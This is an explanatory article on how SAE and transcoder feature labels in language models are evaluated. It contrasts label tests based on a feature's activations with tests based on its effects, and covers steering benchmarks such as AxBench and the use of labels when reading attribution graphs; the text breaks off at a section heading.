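In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five produce a higher average activation than the other five. Pass rates can be far below 50% because most SAE features are inactive on most sentences, and a tie at zero counts as a failure.

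In their output test, the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature fixed at each of four strengths, which gives twelve short texts. The model does the same for two randomly chosen features. A judge then reads the label and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

They obtained labels in several ways:

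- **Activating examples.** An explainer reads passages that strongly activate the feature, as in the usual pipeline. For SAE features, these were the public labels on Neuronpedia.
- **Vocabulary projection.** An explainer reads the 50 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes and the 50 that it most suppresses, according to the model's weights. This takes a single matrix multiplication.
- **Token change.** The researchers amplify the feature on 32 random passages, and an explainer reads the tokens whose logits change most.
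- **Combinations.** Either one explainer reads the raw evidence from several methods and writes one label, or the researchers join the finished labels end to end.

The study covered 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from an instruction-tuned version of Llama. The SAEs were trained either on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, or on the output of MLP layers, one of the two kinds of layer that add to it. For three of these groups, the table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test, with margins of error between 1.4 and 2.9 points.

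| Source of the label | Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | GPT-2 small, residual stream | GPT-2 small, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| Token change | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three, raw evidence | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
| All three, labels joined | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

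Labels from activating examples did far better on the input test than labels from the other two single methods, but all three methods scored similarly on the output test. In the MLP SAEs of GPT-2, switching from activating examples to vocabulary projection cut the input pass rate from 39.7% to 6.3% but slightly raised the output pass rate.

Labels based on effects had their clearest advantage in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, where the output pass rates were 49.2% for activating examples, 54.9% for token change and 56.5% for vocabulary projection. The gap looks larger after allowing for guesses. If the judge recognises the right texts for a share $k$ of labels and guesses on the rest, the pass rate is $k + (1-k)/3$. By this formula, the judge recognised the right texts for about 24% of the labels from activating examples and 35% of those from vocabulary projection. By the same calculation,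 the labels from activating examples for GPT-2's MLP features, which had a pass rate of 34.0%, gave the judge almost no information about effects.

Some labels must have passed one test and failed the other. For the Llama features in the table, 48.2% of the labels from vocabulary projection passed the output test and 20.2% passed the input test, so at least 28% passed only the output test. Many of these will have been lucky guesses. Of the labels written from both activating examples and token changes, 65.8% passed the input test and 48.9% passed the output test, so at least 16.9% described the feature's triggers well enough to pass but not its effects.

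Selecting labels by explanation score did not solve the problem either. For the Llama neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels that Transluce, a research organisation, had chosen from several candidates by simulation score. These labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for ordinary labels based on activating examples. But they did worse on the output test than labels from the methods based on neurons' effects, which need less compute.

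A label can fail the output test without being wrong. The feature may have no recognisable effect at the chosen strength, or its effect may be hard to express in words, in which case no label could pass. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the test as fairly noisy. Comparing labels for the same feature removes much of this problem, because they are all tested on the same texts.

### Four measures of one label

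*FADE* splits the input side into three measures and adds one for effects. A language model does the writing and rating.

**Clarity** asks whether the label is precise enough to produce activating text. A model writes new texts from the label, and the measure compares their activations with those of randomly chosen natural texts:

$$G = |2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1|,$$

where $a_c$ is the activation on a text written from the label and $a_n$ the activation on a random text. If the text written from the label has the higher activation in 80% of pairs, clarity is 0.6.

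**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural texts only. A model rates each text as a clear fit for the label, a partial fit or not a fit, and the calculation excludes partial fits.

**Purity** is the average precision when those rated texts are ranked by activation. It is close to 1 when the texts with the strongest activations all fit the label, and low when the feature also responds to unrelated things.

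**Faithfulness** concerns effects. The subject model continues random texts with the feature at several strengths, and a model rates how many continuations express the label's concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature set to zero and $R_{max}$ is the largest share at any strength, faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{\max(R_{max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

A rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.18/0.90 = 0.20. The formula does not measure whether the continuations are still grammatical, and it largely misses features that suppress a concept.

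Even the three input measures can give conflicting results for the same label. For example, one feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt" and is labeled "belt". Texts that a model writes about belts do not activate it much, so clarity is low. But the natural texts that activate the feature do contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. A single explanation score can hide such differences. Among neurons in a Llama model, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower purity.

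The comparison between input measures and faithfulness is more important for the question of effects. *FADE* scored labels from four sources for 1,000 features of a Gemma Scope SAE:

| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Characteristic words of activating texts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Tokens promoted by the weights | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
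| *FADE*'s own pipeline, from activating examples | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

*FADE*'s own labels scored higher than Neuronpedia's on all three input measures but had the same faithfulness. The labels based on promoted tokens had the lowest clarity and responsiveness but the highest faithfulness. Their advantage of 0.08 is not strong evidence, because *FADE* reports a faithfulness of 0.17 for the Neuronpedia labels in another comparison where their other three scores are identical. But it agrees with what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for Gemma using a different test.

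Very poor labels are less faithful. When *FADE* used a tiny explainer, Llama-3.2-1B, clarity was 0.39 and faithfulness 0.10. With Llama-3.1-8B, they rose to 0.50 and 0.17. With the much stronger GPT-4o, clarity rose to 0.61 but faithfulness stayed at 0.17. Describing the triggers more precisely therefore made no visible difference once labels were roughly on topic. A label has to be at least that good to predict an effect, so explanation scores may help to eliminate nonsense labels.

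Faithfulness also depends on the feature. In Gemma-2-2b, labels for individual neurons had higher average clarity than labels for SAE features (0.67 vs. 0.57) but lower faithfulness (0.01 vs. 0.16). Amplifying a single neuron usually changes the text very little, so even an excellent description of what activates it would be of little use for steering the model.

### Separate labels for triggers and effects

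If one sentence cannot reliably describe both what activates a feature and what the feature does, a pipeline can write separate labels. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that writes one label for a feature's triggers, one for its effects, and one for the relation between them. In the paper's example, a feature is active on words about cats and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The third label would describe the feature as turning a mention of cats into affectionate language.

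DAFI tests the first label on sentences that should activate the feature and on near misses that should not, which is stricter than using random text. The second label's output score is the share of the total logit increase that falls on tokens matching the label, minus a penalty for matching tokens that the feature suppresses. On 100 Gemma Scope features, DAFI's labels had an average output score of 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for token change. Part of this lead comes from DAFI's agent revising its labels for up to ten rounds using feedback from these scores, while token change produces a label in one attempt.

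Liu and colleagues also found that 70.7% of the features with reliable input and output labels had different meanings at the two ends. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had compared labels by hand for 100 Gemma features that passed both of their tests. They judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, in another 23% the two labels described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation. Both samples leave out features that lacked a good input or output label, so neither gives the rate for a whole SAE. Even so, an analyst who reads an input label as a description of the feature's effect will often be at least partly wrong.

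The label for the relation needs more caution. A judge rates it from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supports a coherent link between the two ends. Two researchers rated 40 of these labels without seeing the scores, and they agreed with the judge's pass or fail decision 95.0% and 92.5% of the time. Their agreement shows that the labels make sense to experts, but a convincing label linking cats and cuteness could still fail to predict the effect of a new intervention.

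Even a good label for a feature's effect may not hold in every context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) changes the same feature in different contexts and compares how the output shifts. It cites earlier work in which the effects of steering varied with the input and the wording of the prompt, and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Intervention scoring would miss some of this variation because its prompts all end at a token where the feature is already active, whereas someone who steers a model usually amplifies the feature on prompts that would not have activated it.

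### Which tasks need which description

All of these studies compare how well a label predicts triggers with how well it predicts effects, and neither measures success at a task. The output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues is closer to steering than detection is, but a label passes if a judge can match it to the right one of three sets of texts. It can pass even if the texts are clumsy or ignore the user's request, and the test doesn't involve using the label to find the feature. Liu and colleagues go further and report that DAFI chooses features for steering on AxBench better than a filter based on output scores, which measure how much amplifying a feature promotes the tokens that its own weights point to.

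For some tasks, a label may only need to describe when a feature is active. Suppose the engineer with the refund chatbot wants an alert whenever a customer threatens to complain. The engineer needs a feature that is active in such conversations and labeled accordingly, but its effect on the chatbot's reply doesn't matter. The same is true of searching a dataset for a certain kind of text, and of HypotheSAEs, which uses labels to predict outcomes and never changes a feature. For these tasks, a detection score measures the right property, even if imperfectly. Monitoring is harder if the alert must warn of what the chatbot is about to write, because a feature with obscure triggers and a clear effect on the output could then be more useful.

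Steering and repair both require a description of the feature's effects. If the engineer disables the feature for threats to stop the improper refunds, the refunds may continue even if the label is accurate about customers. The feature might only make the chatbot apologise, while another feature promotes the refund. Amplifying a feature is also an imperfect test for repair, because a feature can push the model towards refunds when amplified but make little difference when removed, if other features promote the same words. A more relevant test is to set the feature to zero on conversations where the error occurs, much as Liu and Deng did for single tokens.

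An analyst tracing a circuit needs to know both what activated a feature and what the feature did next. In the middle layers, a feature's immediate effect is often on other features rather than on any word of the output.

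## Do higher explanation scores help choose features for steering?

Steering is the task with the most direct evidence, because researchers have measured explanation scores and steering success on the same SAEs. An SAE's average score helps somewhat in choosing between SAEs. For choosing a feature within an SAE, the evidence is stronger for short tests of what the feature does. However, one study found features that steered well by matching them to human-written topic tags, and adding a short test of what the features do made only a modest difference.

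### How AxBench measures steering

Someone who steers a model usually wants the text to include a concept without becoming incoherent or ignoring the request. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, checks all three. A language model reads each steered text and gives it 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

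$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}},$$

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and three ratings of 1 give a score of 1. Suppose a user asks for the model's favourite food while someone amplifies a feature labeled "cake". A fluent answer about mangoes scores 0 because it leaves out the concept. A page that repeats the word "cake" also scores 0, because it doesn't answer the question.

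SAEs did badly on AxBench when it first appeared. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reprint its results for two layers of an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (telling the model to include the concept) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
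| Amplifying one SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Each text scores either 0 or at least 1, so an average of 0.191 means at least 81% of the texts scored 0.

Each concept in the SAE test comes from the feature's published label, so the steering score depends on both the label and the feature. A low score can mean that the feature has little effect, or that it has a clear effect the label doesn't describe. For example, the feature that is active on business competition makes the model write about war.

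### Ninety SAEs compared

In their dictionary-level comparison, Wang and colleagues used one SAE for each combination of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five architectures and six levels of sparsity. The architectures differ mainly in how they keep most features at zero. The sparsity levels range from about 50 to about 820 active features per token, out of 16,384. Every SAE takes its input from a layer near the middle of its model.

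For each SAE, they drew 100 labeled features at random and averaged two scores over them. The explanation score came from SAEBench's detection test, in which a judge sees 14 passages of 21 tokens for each feature. Four passages activate the feature and ten are random. If all ten random passages are inactive, a judge that never predicts that the feature is active is right on 10 of the 14 and scores 0.71. Chanin's average of 0.839 on this test is therefore less than halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score of 1.

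Wang and colleagues scored steering with AxBench's method. For each feature, the model responded to ten instructions at six steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to calculate the steering score.

To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's tau. Take any two SAEs. The pair is concordant if the SAE with the higher explanation score also has the higher steering score, and discordant if it has the lower one. Ignoring ties,

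$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The share of concordant pairs is then $(1+\tau)/2$. Across all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, so the SAE with the higher explanation score steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The 95% confidence interval for τ, 0.16 to 0.42, corresponds to 58% to 71% of pairs.

About two thirds of these pairs compare SAEs for different language models, a choice few users face. Within a single model, τ was 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.46 for Qwen, which means that the explanation and steering scores agreed on the order of between 61% and 73% of pairs. The explanation score is therefore about as informative for users who have already chosen a model. τ also varied with the type of SAE. It was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four of the architectures, but −0.20 for the fifth, Gated.

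The largest differences were between levels of sparsity:

| Active features per token | Kendall's τ | Share of pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and τ is clearly different from zero only in the row for the sparsest SAEs. The average τ over the six rows is 0.17, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. This is lower than the overall value of 0.298, so some of the overall agreement may come from differences in sparsity. Explanation scores were highest for sparser SAEs. If sparser SAEs also tended to steer better, the two rankings would agree even if the scores could not predict which of two equally sparse SAEs steers better.

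The scoring test may explain part of the decline. When 820 of 16,384 features are active on each token, the average feature is active on 5% of tokens. If tokens were independent, about two thirds of random 21-token passages would contain at least one activation of that feature, compared with about 6% when 50 features are active per token. Many of the extra activations would be weak, and SAEBench ignores those below 1% of the feature's maximum. Even so, the random passages for a dense SAE probably include many that a judge should mark as active. A label written mainly from strong examples may not fit those passages.

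Noise in the steering scores also weakens the correlation. Each SAE's score is an average over about 500 texts, most of which scored 0. Even if the texts were independent, chance would shift that average by around 0.02. For Gemma-2-2B, the averages for the five architectures ranged only from 0.117 to 0.142, so noise could explain why its SAEs' steering ranking agreed less well with their explanation scores.

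Wang and colleagues also ran the same SAEs through SAEBench's other tests, which don't use labels, and the best SAE varied by test. Sparser SAEs had higher explanation scores and less absorption, a fault in which one feature takes over cases that belong to another. Denser SAEs preserved the language model's original predictions more closely. For Gemma-2-2B, moderately denser SAEs did better at removing a bias and at separating the attributes of an entity. An SAE with the best explanation score may therefore be a poor choice for these other purposes.

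### Does the link vanish among the best features?

The average steering scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 depending on the model. Wang and colleagues suspected that features with hardly any effect were hiding a stronger link, so they looked for a way to leave those features out. Their criterion, Δ Token Confidence, measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. In the version they adopted, it is

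$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{amplified}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{normal}},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying the feature raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9, $\Delta C$ is about −0.59. A large value in either direction marks a feature with a strong effect. The criterion does not use the label, so it can't tell whether the effect has anything to do with the labeled concept.

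They ranked features by the size of the change, steered with several subsets and kept the best one for each SAE. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 for Gemma-2-9B. Choosing the best subset after seeing the results probably overstates these gains, but features in the same SAE clearly differ a lot in how well they steer.

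By the paper's own averages, the new criterion improved on the best existing one, the output score of Arad and colleagues, by about 30%. Selecting by output score gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 for the three models, and the new criterion raised these by 41%, 37% and 13%. The abstract gives the improvement as 52.52%, but that figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. For Gemma-2-2B, for instance, the gains were 146% and 75%, a difference of 71 points. The output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and architecture, most clearly for Gated SAEs on Gemma-2-9B (0.389 vs. 0.143).

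The more important claim is that explanation scores stop predicting steering once these features have been selected. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, Wang and colleagues reported a τ of −0.069. But this compared explanation scores with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering scores after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE steers better before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the first's is 200%. If the second also has the higher explanation score, this analysis counts the pair as evidence against explanation scores, even though the better SAE has the higher one. Explanation scores were positively related to steering scores before selection, so dividing by those steering scores would push τ down even if nothing else had changed.

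Wang and colleagues corrected this in the version they published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, by using the steering score after selection. With this correction, τ was 0.082 (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22), which means the rankings agreed on about 54% of pairs. The earlier arithmetic therefore doesn't fully explain the fall from 0.298, although the two intervals overlap and chance could account for some of it.

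The negative correlations in several subgroups are not distinguishable from zero, although the abstract says that the correlation "can even become negative". The TopK architecture is the only subgroup with a clear result (τ = 0.47). The estimates at the two sparsest levels were 0.25 and 0.29, but each comes from only 15 SAEs and is too uncertain to establish a link.

Wang and colleagues conclude that for the most effective steering features, interpretability is at best irrelevant and may be harmful. Their comparison can't establish this, because it relates the steering score of the selected features to the average explanation score of the whole sample. If ten of an SAE's hundred features steered well and had excellent labels, while the other ninety had poor labels, its average explanation score would be low and its steering score after selection would be high, even though good labels and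 good steering went together. A test of the paper's conclusion would compare the selected features' own explanation scores with how well they steer. The result does suggest that someone who plans to test features by their effects has little reason to choose an SAE for its average explanation score.

### Choosing features by their effects

Arad and colleagues compared individual features within SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They started from the 20 tokens that each feature most promotes according to the model's weights, a list they call $\ell$. The input score measures whether the feature is also active on those tokens. They took between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, found the token with the highest activation in each, and collected these tokens in a set $T$. The input score is the share of them that appear in the list:

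$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature actually makes the model more likely to write the listed tokens. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without the feature strongly amplified. Let $\ell^*$ be the highest-ranked token from the list, $r$ its rank among all tokens, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

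$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right)p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}.$$

For a token near the top of the ranking, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so the output score is close to the rise in that token's probability. On a neutral prompt, the value for the normal run is close to zero, so computing the score takes one run of the model per feature.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer, and most scored near zero on at least one measure. In the first half of the model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Both scores tended to be low in between, which matters for the 90 SAEs because they all take their input from layers near the middle.

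Two of their examples show the difference. A feature in layer 8 that activates on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately has little effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

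Some features that score highly on both measures may still be awkward to steer with. They tend to produce words that often follow their most promoted token, rather than the token itself. For example, one such feature promotes "contact" most strongly, but amplifying the feature makes the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

The input score measures whether a feature is active on the same tokens that it promotes. It differs from an explanation score because it doesn't involve a label. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0, but a label such as "descriptions of a person's appearance" might predict its activity very well. Arad and colleagues conclude that activations have little predictive power for finding good steering features, but their evidence rules out only token overlap as a guide, and a good label might still help.

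The evidence for the output score is stronger. Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 short prompts with each feature amplified and counted how often tokens from the feature's list appeared. Without any filter, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 appearances per text. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens. AxBench is more independent, since its judge looks for the labeled concept:

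| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, which holds if the baseline is AxBench's original results for SAEs (0.191 and 0.140). Compared with the paper's own unfiltered results, the strictest filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The unfiltered scores were already higher than AxBench's. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions than AxBench did, or that the judge model's ratings are unstable.

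Filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the test, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature. The scores for prompting and LoRA still cover every concept. If a filtered SAE scores nearly as well as LoRA, that result therefore applies only to the concepts that remain, and a user who wanted one of the others would need to find a different feature. The output score is most useful for checking a shortlist. Someone who searches the labels for "cake" and finds six candidates can test all six with a few runs of the model.

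### Labels matched to human tags

Researchers could test explanation scores in the same way, by keeping the features whose activity best matches a label and checking whether those features steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) did something close to this in *Steering LLMs?*, and their result is more favourable to labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". They treated a feature as predicting a tag for a post if the share of the post's tokens on which it was active exceeded a threshold.

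They scored each pair of feature and tag with a calibrated version of F1:

$$F1^c = \frac{2TP}{2TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Here $TP$ counts tagged posts where the feature exceeds the threshold, $FP$ counts untagged posts where it does, and $FN$ counts tagged posts where it doesn't. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant they set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false positive counts ten times as much as a missed post. The score therefore favours features that are active almost exclusively on posts about the topic, even if they miss many of those posts. They found this weighting by trial and error, and suspect it works well because users often leave out a tag for a topic their post mentions only briefly.

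This match score is similar to an explanation score. Both measure how closely a feature's activity follows a short description, but here the people who wrote the posts decide where the description applies, instead of a judge model. The match score also favours features that are active repeatedly within a post. The lowest threshold considered was 5% of a post's tokens, so a feature that is active only on an occasional word would not qualify. Features that stay active throughout a text on baseball may be better suited to making a model write about baseball.

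Jørgensen and Hansen dropped rare tags, along with features whose output score was below 0.001, then kept the 50 best tag-feature pairs for each forum. They used these features to steer an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B in layers 17 and 32, and used AxBench's judge to check the output for the tag. On several forums, the average steering score was about as high as AxBench's figure for LoRA, but below its figure for prompting. Randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia labels scored about as poorly as SAEs did in AxBench's original results.

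They then removed the output score from the selection and chose features only by how well they matched the tag. Performance fell modestly. This is the best evidence so far that a close match between a feature and a description can identify features that steer well. But it doesn't show that testing features' effects is unnecessary, because the filter they removed was lenient. Arad and colleagues found that a minimum output score of 0.001 raised the steering score by only 0.028 in layer 31 and 0.080 in layer 20, while a minimum of 0.1 raised it by 0.253 in layer 20.

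The features might have steered well for several other reasons. The pipeline kept only tags that appeared on at least 50 posts, and Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that such topics are probably popular elsewhere too. An SAE is more likely to learn a clean feature for a common topic. Tags are also simpler than typical labels, and "baseball" is easier to work into a reply than "verbs that link a subject to additional information". Prompting also improved when the judge looked for tags, which suggests the task had become easier.

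Their answer to the second objection relies on the concept rating, the only one of AxBench's three ratings that depends on the label. Steering scored well below prompting on this rating with Neuronpedia labels, but the gap mostly closed with tags. They argue that if the tags had merely been easier for the judge to recognise, both methods should have benefited. However, prompting can't rise much once its score is close to the maximum of 2, so we would also expect an easier task to narrow the gap.

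Another comparison in the paper addresses simple labels more directly by evaluating pipeline-selected features and randomly chosen features under their original Neuronpedia labels. The selected features still steered better, even without the output score, so the advantage can't come entirely from the wording of the labels. It could still come from popular topics, since the pipeline would have selected features for those topics whatever their labels.

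The steering procedure was also more favorable to steering than AxBench's, because Jørgensen and Hansen used cross-validation to choose the best strength for each feature, while AxBench used one strength for all features. They also tuned two settings of the match score to improve concept ratings on seven of the forums in layer 32, so even the selection without the output score benefited from some information about steering. They excluded four forums and all of layer 17 from this tuning, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to the tuning data.

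The study compares feature-label pairs, so it supports using a strict match score to decide which features to try. It doesn't show how much a better label helps for a given feature. To measure that, a judge would have to rate the same steered texts against both the tag and the Neuronpedia label.

Jørgensen and Hansen also report that sparsity made little difference to steering. This is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, although Jørgensen and Hansen present it as a contrast. The table for the 90 SAEs shows how well explanation scores predicted steering at each level of sparsity, and a dense SAE's features could steer well even if the scores didn't predict which SAE was best.

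Errors by AxBench's judge affect all of these studies. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some texts that clearly matched the tag. In a small trial, Danish bachelor students rated some texts higher than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another. A concept rating of 0 makes a text's steering score 0, so a few mistaken zeros can hide a useful feature when its score comes from only five texts.

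Prompting works better than steering with features, so choosing the right features matters less to someone who only wants a model to write about a topic. Jørgensen and Hansen describe such steering as "controlled damage" and see its main value in research, where a successful intervention can confirm that a label is right. On that view, researchers can use steering to test labels and need not choose labels for how well they help people steer.

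### Choosing features without labels

Researchers can also find features for a task without using labels. A common method is to run the model on texts that show the desired behaviour and on texts that don't, then choose the features whose activity differs most. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested four such methods on three tasks: changing sentiment, reducing toxicity and resolving conflicts between what a model has learned and what is in the prompt. These methods steer with many features at once instead of one.

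Choosing features by their activity worked reasonably well on the sentiment task with Llama-2-7B. The success rate was 38% without steering and 60% with features chosen by the difference in their average activation. So knowing when features are active can help with steering, provided that the information comes from texts that resemble the task. The exact ranking mattered less. When the researchers kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random selection from those ranked 51st to 150th, some of the 32 random combinations did better than the original top 100. A few would be expected to do so by luck, but adding features whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones improved results systematically, raising the success rate in all 24 comparisons by at most 4.5 percentage points.

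The similarity between a feature's direction and others in the SAE also helps predict how easily that feature alone can steer the model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found, for each feature related to refusing harmful requests that they studied, the smallest steering strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. They compared this strength with the feature's neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between its direction and the 50 most similar directions in the SAE. Calculating neighbour density requires only the SAE's weights, with no labels or model runs.

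Features with more close neighbours tended to need less steering strength. The rank correlation between neighbour density and required strength was −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 in layer 20 of the 2B model. It was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at about −0.2, and absent among the Qwen3-8B features that could reach the target. Even where the correlation was strongest, neighbour density helped to rank features but could not predict the strength a feature would need. The study covers only one behaviour, and its keyword-based test missed 42.5% of refusals.

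Khan and colleagues suggest that steering one feature also pushes the model along similar directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of one also adds 2 units along the other. Features with directions similar to those of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. Easy steering may therefore depend on a group of related features, and the label of the amplified feature would describe only part of what changes.

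This could cause side effects if some neighbours are unrelated to the intended behaviour. Khan and colleagues leave that question for later work. Concern about unreliable steering goes back at least to *Evaluating Feature Steering*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic tried to reduce social biases by amplifying or suppressing features. Arad and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a feature's activations can differ from its effect on the output, and that choosing features by their activations makes steering less consistent.

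AxBench would miss many side effects because it rates only whether the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. If the engineer with the refund chatbot amplified a feature labeled "polite refusal", the replies might receive full marks on all three while the chatbot became more likely to turn down valid refund requests. Neither a high explanation score nor a high steering score would reveal this, so the engineer would also have to test the steered chatbot on requests it should accept.

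## Do labels help analysts trace circuits?

An analyst who traces a circuit starts from one output and works back to the features that produced it. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have computed that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it may have linked Dallas to Austin directly because the two names often appear together. Researchers at Anthropic used this prompt in 2025 to look for two-step reasoning, and others now use it to test automated methods.

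Labels clearly matter for tracing circuits. In one experiment, an intervention usually succeeded, but it failed every time after the researchers shuffled the labels. It is much less clear whether labels with higher explanation scores lead analysts to better conclusions.

### How an attribution graph is built

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. The features often come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from its input.

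A language model's computation is nonlinear, so the contributions of its features don't simply add up. To get around this, researchers build a replacement model that behaves linearly near the prompt, partly by holding attention fixed. A feature's contribution to the output is then

$$\alpha = a \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation and $y$ is the logit of the predicted token. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4, and each extra unit would raise the logit of "Austin" by 0.5, the feature contributes 2. Putting another feature's activation in place of $y$ gives the strength of the edge between the two features.

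Software then discards the nodes with little influence, but many remain. Birardi and Paulo (2026) write in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B routinely has 600 to 5,000 features, and that an experienced analyst needs about two hours to read one.

None of these steps uses a label. A wrong label leaves the graph unchanged, but it can mislead the analyst about what the graph shows and which features to test.

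### Where labels enter

The analyst first reads features one at a time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives several labels from the Dallas graph. One feature is active on "Texas" and Texan place names. Another is labeled "say capital city" because it is active on words such as "in" and "from" just before a place name and promotes names such as "Washington" and "Beijing".

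Next, the analyst combines features with similar roles into supernodes, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". The analyst then uses the edges between supernodes to form a hypothesis, such as that "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "say a capital" to promote "Austin". As a demanding test, the analyst might suppress the Texas features and amplify features for California. The hypothesis passes if the model then answers "Sacramento".

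Even an accurate label can mislead someone reading a graph. One feature in the Dallas graph is labeled as relating to capital in economics, and it does respond to "capital" in text about loans and financial markets. It is presumably active on this prompt because of the word "capital", not because the model is processing anything about finance. An explanation score is calculated over many passages, so it doesn't measure what a feature is doing on a particular prompt.

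### Grouping features by their labels

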